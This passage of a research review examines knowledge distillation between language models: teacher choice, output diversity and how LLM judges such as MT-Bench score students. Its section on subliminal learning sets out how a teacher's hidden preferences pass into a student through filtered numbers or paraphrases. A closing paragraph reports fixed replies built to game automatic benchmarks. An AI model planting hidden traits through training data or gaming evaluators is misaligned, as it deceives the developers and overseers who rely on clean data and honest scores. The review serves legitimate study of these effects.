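A student that copied its teacher perfectly would make the same mistakes, so Gudibande and colleagues described the teacher as a rough upper limit. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* similarly concludes that a teacher's ability limits its student's. In that study, the reasoning teacher scored 88.6 on summaries and its student 75.1, while the chat teacher scored 68.8 and its student 56.9. Both students scored 12 to 14 points below their teachers, so their own size may have limited them more than their teachers did.

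Students can also outperform their teachers. In one of Guha and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. DeepSeek-R1 labelled each of 2,000 cases five times, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to the most common label. The student reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 27.1% for the Qwen model before training.

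Voting can explain how this happened. If a teacher is right 73.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, at least three of its five answers will be right in

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.739)^k(0.261)^{5-k} \approx 88\%$$

of cases. Real mistakes tend to recur, so the true figure is probably lower, but the selected labels can still be more accurate than a single answer. The student learns to give in one attempt what the teacher could give only by voting.

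Better prompts can have a similar effect. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 405B detailed instructions for each task, such as telling it to reason before answering. They then trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to produce its answers from a short, plain prompt. On some datasets, the students matched or beat the teacher's accuracy when its prompt had no worked examples.

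In both cases, the training text was better than what the teacher would normally write. The quality of that text limits a student more directly than the teacher's score does, and the student's size and starting ability limit how much it can learn from the text. A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a stronger student. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the students' reasoning was about as long as their teachers', but the highest-scoring teacher produced the lowest-scoring student.

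## How the choice and number of teachers matter

A teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how good its students will be, so developers need other grounds for choosing one. Besides ability, students pick up their teacher's habits, such as a way of formatting answers or frequent use of certain words. If many developers choose the same teacher, their assistants may become more alike.

### The same requests answered by more than 50 models

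Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, compared teachers on the same requests. They took the users' messages from more than a million conversations in WildChat, a log of people talking to ChatGPT, and had over 50 open-weight models (0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters) write new replies.

They then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers. The table gives the students' scores on four of the nine tests. In AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, an LLM judge rates answers to open-ended requests. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice exam.

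| Teacher | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini 52B | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ 104B | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 | 32 |

The choice of teacher tripled the AlpacaEval score but changed the exam score by only four points. It mattered most for how much a judge liked the answers and how well the student followed instructions. A teacher's size was a poor guide to how well its student would do, since the largest teacher produced the student with the lowest AlpacaEval score. On three of the nine tests, the best teacher had fewer than 10 billion parameters, although its lead was within the margin of error each time.

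A good teacher could also make up for a smaller dataset. Feuer and Hegde combined about 247,000 of the Qwen2.5 conversations with 120,000 exam questions and algebra problems. A student trained on this mixture scored higher on average over the nine tests than one trained on Tülu 3's SFT data, which has about two and a half times as many examples.

### What the students picked up

Feuer and Hegde counted formatting marks in the answers of two teachers and their students to the same 80 MT-Bench turns, and found that the students' formatting closely matched their teachers'.

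| Model | Bold passages | Bulleted lists | Third-level headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 741 | 230 | 135 |
| Its student | 808 | 260 | 149 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 406 | 116 | 22 |
| Its student | 331 | 109 | 32 |

Both students were trained from the same base model on the same requests, yet one used bold more than twice as often as the other. This is some of the clearest evidence in the literature that the teacher's text, not the base model, determines a trait of the student.

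The teachers' strengths carried over to their students less reliably. Feuer and Hegde compared these two teachers and their students on six tests, and the better teacher had the better student on three, as chance would predict. But six comparisons are very few. Even if the better teacher had the better student 80% of the time, about one set of six comparisons in ten would show three or fewer matches.

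The judge's comments on MT-Bench suggest why style and strength diverged. The judge usually preferred the Qwen student to the Llama student, describing its answers as comprehensive and detailed. In five turns, the Llama teacher won where its student had lost, and in four of those the judge marked the student down for factual errors. The student had copied the form of its teacher's answers without the knowledge behind them, much as Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 with models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

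### Fit between teacher and student

A student may learn more easily from text similar to what it would write itself. To test this, Feuer and Hegde also trained the Qwen2 7B base model. Its average score over the nine tests was 0.43 when its own chat version was the teacher and 0.39 when the teacher was a Llama model of similar size. For the Llama base model, a Llama teacher raised the average only from 0.35 to 0.36. On AlpacaEval, the large Qwen model was by far the best teacher for Llama too, so a teacher from the same family helps, but other qualities can matter more.

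*Stronger Models are Not Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, a 2024 paper from the team behind Magpie, had reached a similar conclusion. Larger or better-scoring models often produced worse students than smaller ones did. The paper proposed choosing a teacher by a reward model's score for its answers, with a deduction if the base model assigns the text a low probability.

That rule makes sense for test scores but could reduce variety. A student assigns the highest probability to its own text, and training on that text made Schaffelder and Gatt's smaller student worse at predicting human answers. A developer who wants a student to learn new ways of answering may have to choose a teacher that fits the student less well.

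### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

Students can also pick up traits that are harder to see in the training text than formatting. In *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), Shimabucoro and colleagues found that training on a teacher's answers changed students' measured social biases, their toxicity and their preferences when judging other models' text, even though the requests seemed neutral. They called this passive inheritance.

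In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after this training, although it had trained only on numbers.

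Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase statements about subjects such as microscopes and software updates. They kept only the paraphrases that another model scored as most faithful. A second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of these, named dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles and two or three for elephants and wolves. For owls it was not statistically significant.

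They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The paraphrases kept the insults, but the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher made no significant difference, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone don't explain the increase. Checking the meaning of every sentence in this dataset would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

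The transfer can extend to related preferences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours and found that a student's preference for things similar to the teacher's favourite also rose, sometimes more than its preference for the favourite itself.

### Whether teacher and student must share a starting model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Telling a model to love an animal shifts its activations in roughly one direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it puts in a list. A student with the same starting weights can match those lists by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for the animal. When the researchers removed this direction from the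 teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the preference.

A different model represents the same ideas along different directions, so the teacher's lists shouldn't push it towards the animal. Most early attempts to transfer preferences between unrelated models through numbers did fail. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the limits of this transfer by varying what teacher and student had in common. They used small base models, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, and counted a run as a success if the student showed a stronger preference for the animal than every control student did.

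| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither, and different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has over three times as many successes as chance would usually produce, so a shared starting model isn't strictly necessary, but it greatly affects the size of the effect. The last column leaves out the many runs that failed.

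Part of what passed to the student was a habit of using certain numbers, which resembles a habit of using certain words. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as the teacher had used it. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they updated all of a model's weights. It was also fragile in other ways. For example, one student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given its training system prompt, but in only 13% when given no system prompt.

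Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*) agree that restricting the update strengthens the effect. With about 26,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student chose cats 87% of the time when trained with the most restricted form of LoRA and 3% with full fine-tuning. But other restrictions also strengthened the effect, as did adding more distinct examples, so they don't think LoRA itself is the cause. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in Pythia with full fine-tuning, so a large developer that trains all the weights on millions of examples can't assume it is safe from the effect.

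The strength of the effect also depends on the model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment and found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control.

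These students became narrower in that they gave one answer far more often than before. But in every case the researchers had first given the teacher an unusually strong preference. The experiments don't show whether a milder habit, such as comparing time to a river, would pass through text that never mentions time.

Most chat assistants learn from teachers outside their own model family. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues found that preferences could pass between families through filtered answers to Alpaca's requests, but people and LLM judges could often spot traces of the preferences in those answers. For most developers, the main concern is therefore habits that a careful reader could find. Transfer that readers can't detect is more plausible when a company trains a new model on an older version's text, or uses a method like Magpie within one model family.

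### Why several teachers help only if they differ

Using several teachers seems an obvious way to avoid copying one model's habits. How much variety this adds depends on how much the teachers disagree. Suppose teacher $i$ writes a share $w_i$ of the answers and gives answer $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$. The combined text then has probabilities $m(y) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y)$, and its entropy is

$$H(m) = \sum_i w_i H(p_i) + \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, m)$$

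This follows because $-\sum_y m(y) \log m(y)$ is a weighted sum of $-\sum_y p_i(y)\log m(y)$ over the teachers. Each of those terms equals $H(p_i)$ plus the divergence of $p_i$ from $m$, by the same identity that describes the SFT loss. The first sum in the result is the average variety of the individual teachers' answers. The second is zero if the teachers all answer alike and grows as they disagree.

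The table applies the formula to two teachers that each write half the metaphors about time. They use only rivers and thieves. Entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Rivers and thieves, teacher A | Rivers and thieves, teacher B | Average entropy | Added by disagreement | Entropy of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
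| 80%, 20% | 60%, 40% | 0.587 | 0.024 | 0.611 |

In the first row, two repetitive teachers with opposite favourites give an even mixture, with 0.69 nats and two effective metaphors. In the second row, the teachers agree, so the mixture has the same 0.33 nats as either teacher alone, or about 1.4 effective metaphors. The last row, where the second teacher adds almost nothing, is probably closer to practice, because models often share a favourite. Mixing $k$ teachers can add at most $\log k$ nats, so two teachers can at most double the effective number of answers.

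The formula applies to each request separately, so it matters how a developer divides requests among teachers. If one teacher writes all the mathematics and another all the poems, each poem request still has only one teacher, even though the dataset has two. Olmo 3 Think had two main teachers, with requests divided between them in much this way. For more variety, a developer could have every teacher answer every kind of request.

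Disagreement also isn't always worth having. A teacher that makes unusual mistakes will differ from the others and raise the entropy of the mixture.

Feuer and Hegde found no benefit from mixing teachers. They trained Llama students on half a million conversations from one teacher, or on the same number drawn equally from two. Each two-teacher student's average score fell between the average scores of the students trained on either teacher alone, or matched the lower one. One two-teacher student scored higher on MT-Bench than both of its one-teacher counterparts (6.82 against 6.51 and 6.39), but the student with 6.51 scored 6.72 in another of the paper's comparisons, so the lead may be noise.

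They conclude that developers should pick the best teacher instead of blending several. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants high scores, but none of the nine tests measures output diversity. Using four teachers did make Schaffelder and Gatt's students better at predicting human text.

### How much today's models differ

Adding more teachers won't help if they all give much the same answers. The available models do overlap, but they are far from interchangeable, even though Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* suggested that their answers are nearly the same. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another, which came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be one if the models' answers had nothing in common and about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

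Qiu and colleagues give a more detailed picture of 18 models. For each measure, they compared the average distance between answers from one model ($D_{\text{within}}$), from different models ($D_{\text{between}}$), and between random answers to any request ($D_{\text{random}}$):

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

A score of 1 means a different model's answer is no further away than another answer from the same model, and a score of 0 means it is as far away as a random text.

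| Measure | $N$ |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.805 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Range of vocabulary | 0.332 |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 |

The models' answers were similar in content, but each model started and finished its answers in its own way. Mixing teachers like these would therefore add much more variety to a student's openings and formatting than to the content of its answers.

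The 0.905 somewhat exaggerates how similar the answers are in meaning, because most random pairs answer different requests and so are very far apart. Embedding distances averaged 0.176 between answers from different models, about 70% more than the 0.101 between answers from the same model. A second teacher can therefore still add some variety of content.

### Whether models are growing more alike

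Studies of whether models are becoming more alike seem to contradict one another, mainly because they measure different things. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The embedding distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on requests for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on a broader set of open-ended requests.

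Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distances between models shrank by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But differences in content, measured sentence by sentence, grew by 9.6% over the same period, and differences in closing phrases more than doubled. Models may be covering the same broad themes while differing more in detail. This could partly explain the drop that Patel and colleagues report, since they used only embeddings and treated each list of uses as a single text.

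Individual models have come to make a wider range of claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims that implied each other, and calculated the effective number of different claims. This number rose over about three years of releases in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5.

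This is compatible with the finding that models increasingly repeat themselves, because Wright and colleagues varied the wording of the request, while Qiu and colleagues repeated the same request. A model can write nearly the same essay on democracy each time someone requests one and still bring up different facts when asked for a speech or a summary.

All 27 models gave fewer distinct claims than the top pages of a Google search. The search results contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most diverse model. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied, but these figures make it about 16% less.) The true gap may be larger, because Wright and colleagues used at most 40 pages per topic. Giving models search results to read before answering made their claims considerably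 more varied.

Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so settle on the same facts. Small models may instead invent more claims, which would count as variety because the measure doesn't check whether a claim is true.

### Whether shared teachers are the cause

None of these comparisons can show how much of the similarity between models comes from shared teachers. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for one provider distilling another's models, or for overlapping training data. Models could also converge because they read the same web pages or because people everywhere prefer the same kinds of answer.

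Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each training stage. Many of the models' distinctive openings and formatting appeared during SFT. Their answers then grew closer in meaning during preference training (DPO), where the embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 to 0.172. This is consistent with teachers shaping the form of answers and preference training making their content more similar. But both models come from the same developer, and part of Olmo 3's training data comes from Tülu 3.

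A cleaner test would be to train several base models on text from each of several teachers and check whether the students' answers group by teacher or by base model. Formatting would probably group by teacher, given how closely students copied their teachers' use of bold and headings. The evidence from base models suggests that pretraining would influence the choice of metaphor more than the teacher would.

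### Dependence on other companies' models

Several companies that sell access to the strongest models forbid customers to use the output to build competing models. OpenAI's terms already did so in March 2023, and Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research. Licences for open-weight models vary. Meta barred developers from using Llama's output to improve other language models until it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. DeepSeek allows developers to train other models on R1's output.

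These rules have led to public disputes. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American companies' models.

In 2025, before the 2026 accusations, DeepSeek responded to suspicions about R1. It wrote that it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

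We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much of the text a company trained on, or what effect that text had. Similar answers wouldn't prove deliberate copying either, because a model can learn to write like another from text on the open web, as DeepSeek's explanation implies.

Depending on a closed model is also risky because its owner can withdraw it. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. When van der Weijden and colleagues tried to repeat the work in 2026, OpenAI no longer offered that service, so they had to use open-weight models instead.

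## What Vicuna-Bench and MT-Bench measure

Developers depend on other companies' models to grade assistants as well as to train them. Since 2023, many tests of chat assistants have used an LLM judge, a language model (often GPT-4) that scores or compares answers. Two of the earliest such tests, Vicuna-Bench and MT-Bench, supplied much of the evidence that a model trained on ChatGPT's text could nearly match ChatGPT. Both score a single answer to each question, so neither can detect a loss of output diversity.

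### Where "90% of ChatGPT's quality" came from

LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023 in a blog post whose title claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality". A note for the asterisk called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, including roleplay, coding, mathematics and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities), and selected ten from each. These 80 questions became known as Vicuna-Bench.

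Five chatbots answered the questions. GPT-4 then scored Vicuna's answer and another chatbot's side by side, each out of 10, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The table shows the totals over all 80 questions.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
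| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The famous figure is the last one, rounded down. It is hard to interpret as a share of ChatGPT's quality because Vicuna's total varied from 638 to 704 depending on which model's answers GPT-4 scored alongside its own. The scores were also generous. LLaMA, a base model, averaged 6.4 out of 10, and dividing its total by ChatGPT's would give it 74% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions. The post also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

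### Two turns in eight categories

The same group soon replaced these questions with harder ones. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe 80 questions they wrote by hand, ten each in writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. One question asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

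For the usual MT-Bench score, GPT-4 reads one assistant's answers, gives a short explanation and scores each turn from 1 to 10. The final score is the average over all 160 turns. GPT-4 can also compare two assistants' answers directly, and the researchers used this method for much of their work checking GPT-4's judgments against human votes.

Vicuna, the student model, looked weaker on MT-Bench. LLaMA 13B scored 2.61, and a version of Vicuna 13B trained on more conversations scored 6.39. That was 80% of the 7.94 scored by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release. The gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 depended heavily on the subject. Against the other models in the comparison, Vicuna won 47.5% of the time in the humanities, close to GPT-3.5's 53.8%, but only 18.0% in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

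### How often GPT-4 agreed with experts

To check GPT-4's judgements, the researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. This gave about 3,000 votes. The table shows how often two judges agreed on the first turn.

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those where both judges picked a winner | 85% | 81% | 50% |
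| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could replace one of these experts, but some of the comparisons were easy to judge. The six models ranged from the LLaMA base model to GPT-4 itself. Agreement was about 70% for pairs of similar strength and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

GPT-4 can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge. Suppose three experts vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts. A fairer ceiling is how often an individual expert agreed with the majority of experts, which was 90% when both picked a winner.

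When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the experts had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive.

Like GPT-4, the experts decided which of two answers was better. They never read several answers from one model to the same question, so even perfect agreement between them and GPT-4 would not make MT-Bench a test of how varied a model's answers are.

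### Order, length, mathematics and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the answers affects an LLM judge's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, to get two answers of similar quality, and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

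The order of the two answers mattered most for open-ended questions. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 86% of comparisons in mathematics and coding, but for only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. The researchers therefore counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. The 1-to-10 score avoids this problem because the judge reads one assistant's answers at a time.

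"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether judges favour longer answers by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of that list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. The padding was crude, so a judge that rejects it might still favour a long answer that adds a little new information.

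Wrong answers easily misled GPT-4 when it judged mathematics questions. In one example, the correct total for ten books was $280, but one assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct, although it reached $280 when it solved the problem separately. In 20 comparisons based on ten mathematics questions, it judged a wrong answer correct 14 times. The number fell to six when it had to solve the problem before judging, and to three when it also had its own separate solution as a reference.

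The evidence that model judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The researchers had too little data to tell whether this was a real bias.

### Three thousand conversations against the full set

The same paper compares training sets, and the table shows how LLaMA 7B scored after training on each one. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, is scored out of 100.

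| Training text | Tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca's examples | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| First turns of all the conversations | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| All the conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Training on the full set, which has 77 times as many tokens as the selected one, raised MMLU scores by nearly ten points and MT-Bench scores by 0.05. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small, high-quality dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers but can't improve MMLU much. This matches the crowd ratings of imitation models, which also stopped rising long before all the training text had been used.

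However, the two sets differed in quality as well as size. To build the small one, the researchers took conversations with at least three turns by GPT-4, sorted them into 3,000 clusters and kept the most central conversation in each. The rest of the ShareGPT data presumably included many answers from weaker versions of ChatGPT. The small set's higher quality may have made up for its size, so adding more text of equal quality might still change MT-Bench scores.

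Alpaca's examples contain almost as many tokens in total as the selected conversations, but the student trained on Alpaca scored 1.4 points lower on MT-Bench and almost three points higher on MMLU. Alpaca's answers average 65 tokens, while those in the selected conversations average 343. Alpaca's examples also have only one turn each, whereas MT-Bench includes a follow-up question. Much of the difference in MT-Bench scores could therefore come from the length and form of the answers.

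This student was trained for five epochs on 3,000 conversations, so its answers might well be less varied than those of a student trained on the full set, but MT-Bench can't show whether they are.

### Why variety doesn't affect the score

Let $p_t(y)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ at turn $t$, and let $s_t(y)$ be the judge's score for that answer. A model's expected MT-Bench score is

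$$S = \frac{1}{160}\sum_{t=1}^{160}\sum_y p_t(y)\,s_t(y)$$

This formula depends only on the average quality of the answers. Suppose GPT-4 would give 8 points to each of fifty different blog posts about Hawaii. A model that writes each of the fifty equally often and a model that always writes the first one both have an expected score of 8.

A model can score higher by repeating itself. If three posts would score 8.2, 8.0 and 7.8, a model that writes each a third of the time averages 8.0, while one that always writes the first averages 8.2. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model will tend to choose the second, so selecting models by score can make their answers less varied, much as preference training does.

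GPT-4's instructions list creativity among the things to consider, so a tired metaphor might lower an answer's score. But a judge that reads one answer can't detect whether the same clever idea appears in other answers to the same question. It also reads each question separately, so an assistant isn't penalized for starting every essay the same way. Researchers can look for that kind of repetition in the saved answers, as Feuer and Hegde did when they counted headings and bold passages in answers to MT-Bench.

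MT-Bench is typical in scoring a single answer to each question. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single answer or the best of several.

### How small a difference the score can show

With only 160 turns, small differences between models may be noise. If the scores for individual turns have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the average is

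$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{160}} \approx 0.2$$

This calculation treats the two turns of a question as independent, but they are probably related, since a poor first answer makes a good follow-up harder. The true error is therefore likely to be larger. If the two turns always received the same score, there would be only 80 independent values and the error would be 0.28.

Two models answer the same questions, so some of the variation in their scores cancels when we compare them. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.2, and a difference must reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant. By that standard, the scores of 5.95, 6.00 and 6.04 are indistinguishable, while the gap between Alpaca's 4.54 and the rest is clearly real. Vicuna 13B's lead of 0.39 over the 7B model is borderline.

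Results for a single category are much less certain. The writing category has only 20 turns, so each model's score has an error of about 0.56. MT-Bench would probably not detect a slight change in writing quality caused by greater variety.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

GPT-4 wrote the assistant's side of the 3,000 selected conversations and then graded the student trained on them. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to its own style of writing, it may also give them to a student that has learned that style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each as both teacher and judge.

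Each teacher answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a base model on each set of answers, then had the judges compare the resulting students' answers to test requests. For teachers A and B, let $w_{AA}$ be the win rate of A's student when A judges, and $\bar{w}_A$ its average win rate under both judges. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-\bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right)$$

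Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Each student averages 50% across the two judges, and 60% is a fifth higher than 50%, so the score is 20%. The table averages the scores over two sets of test requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
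| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias score is large in the first two rows and near zero in the third, where the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, rated the students alike. They may have had no bias towards their own students, or they may both rate the same kind of answer highly. The comparison can't separate these possibilities because it has no human votes to show which student was better.

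The bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. The bias score for the Mistral students was 23.6% when the teachers themselves were the judges, 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The bias also depended on how the student had learned. The score was 5.2% for students trained with DPO on a teacher's preferences, and there was no bias (−2.7%) for a student that only saw four of the teacher's examples in its prompt. Copying a teacher's finished text therefore seems to be the main cause of the bias.

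Much of the effect comes from style and format. In a later test, a Qwen model rewrote the students' answers to remove distinctive features while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format lowered it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers when asked, but a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. So a judge could favour traces of the teacher in a student's answer without identifying their source.

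Li and colleagues did use human votes in another experiment, where one answer in each comparison came from a model related to GPT-4 by training, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other one. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers did not help, although rewriting had helped in the other test.

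Part of the 5.95 on MT-Bench may therefore be due to resemblance to GPT-4. Resemblance probably doesn't explain most of the score, because expert votes gave the six models win rates similar to those from GPT-4's verdicts. But even a modest bias matters when assessing loss of diversity. A student that moves closer to its teacher's style also becomes more like the teacher's other students, and a judge related to the teacher may score that change as an improvement.

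### Newer benchmarks and better judges

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, so later models could improve on it by only about one point. The best verified score before October 2024 was 8.96, perhaps under a different version of the judge. MT-Bench can still separate small student models that score around 6 or 7, but it has little room to separate the strongest assistants, which have improved a lot since 2023.

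Two larger tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, took over much of its role. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with its own. The main score corrects for length by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4's. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 difficult requests with those of an older GPT-4. The requests come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. More requests make the averages more precise, and the length correction removes one known bias. The scores still don't depend on variety, because each model answers each request only once.

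A model can get high scores by giving the same answer to every request. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) designed fixed replies, unrelated to the requests, that scored 9.55 on MT-Bench, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Because they were deliberately cheating, their results are better evidence that the benchmarks are poorly secured than that they misjudge honest models.

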